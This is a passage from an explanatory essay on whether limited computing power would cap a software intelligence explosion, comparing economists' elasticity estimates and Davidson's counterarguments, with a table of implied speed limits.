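- **Counting total research compute**, they found an elasticity of 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that they seemed to be using it in place of people.
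- **Counting experiments close in size to the largest models**, they found an elasticity of -0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers would bring no progress at all without more experiments.

The results differ because the largest models grew quickly. Each unit of computation became cheaper, but the cost of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages. In the second version, better algorithms don't remove this cost, because companies also use them to train more capable leading models, and experiments must still be close to those models in size.

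We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, from one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues instead cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The results could be wrong if the ratio changed over time, though a constant error would not affect them. The first version is also uncertain because its elasticity fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently.

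Some historical evidence supports the second version. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. But developers already use small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and AI researchers might learn to do this much better.

If computing power and researchers can replace each other, headroom affects the speed of takeoff much as Davidson and Houlden's simulation suggests. But if AI research needs ever larger experiments, a fixed stock of chips will slow progress however much headroom remains. Whitfill and Wu's model then allows an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

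### A speed limit from fixed computing power

Erdil and Barnett forecast in 2025 that self-improvement would bring less than one order of magnitude of progress. They based this on an estimate, cited in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. They think the elasticity in AI research may be similar.

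Erdil and Barnett offer two other pieces of evidence. Of the software fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, which suggests that experiments matter. Programmers have also automated much of their own work over the decades without causing an explosion in research. Erdil and Barnett admit that all this evidence is weak and that AI research could be an exception.

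In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson first tried to reconstruct the argument with the formula economists use to combine two inputs. If researchers and computing power have equal weight and the elasticity σ is below 1, the formula caps speed at 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) times today's, even with unlimited researchers.

The table shows this maximum. The last column estimates how much software would improve in the first year if progress started at the maximum and ideas then became harder to find at Davidson and Houlden's median rate. The column uses their scale, on which one OOM of progress is eight doublings of software.

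| Elasticity | Maximum speed relative to today | Software progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2-fold | 0.6 OOMs |
| 0.71 (about the manufacturing estimate) | 6-fold | 1.2 OOMs |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 2.3 OOMs |
| 0.87 | 102-fold | 3.1 OOMs |
| 0.91 | 1,024-fold | 4.7 OOMs |
| 1.00 | no limit | no limit from computing power |

Erdil and Barnett give no calculation for their figure of less than one OOM, but the second row comes close to that figure. Software would take two more years to get from 1.2 to 1.9 OOMs. Even a ceiling 6 OOMs away would then be out of reach, so a ceiling 16 OOMs away would make little difference to the takeoff.

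Davidson doubts that the manufacturing estimate applies. Economists usually measure elasticity where the ratio of labor to capital changes only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganize production to use whatever they have most of. A factory might need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their work within days or weeks.

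Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such, and that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. Skeptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. He points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were essential, he says, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

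That reply is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer's benefits grow with scale, because larger training runs would have kept measured progress high even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

Davidson's strongest reason is that the economic estimates imply very low speed limits. He finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely intelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could design better experiments, end failing experiments early and improve every part of the software. He doubts even a limit below 30-fold, so he expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgment on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has been able to test it.

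Within that range, computing power would make little difference until AI provided about 100,000 times as much research labor as people do now. Davidson concludes that a shortage of chips probably wouldn't prevent the early stages of an explosion but could stop it after a few orders of magnitude. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. Under the table's assumptions, such a rise would require an elasticity above 0.91.

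Erdil and Barnett expect AI to accelerate progress mainly by automating work throughout the economy, including chip production. If they are right, software headroom would still affect how much AI improves over the years as companies build more data centers, but it would have little effect on how much AI could improve in the first few months after matching human researchers.
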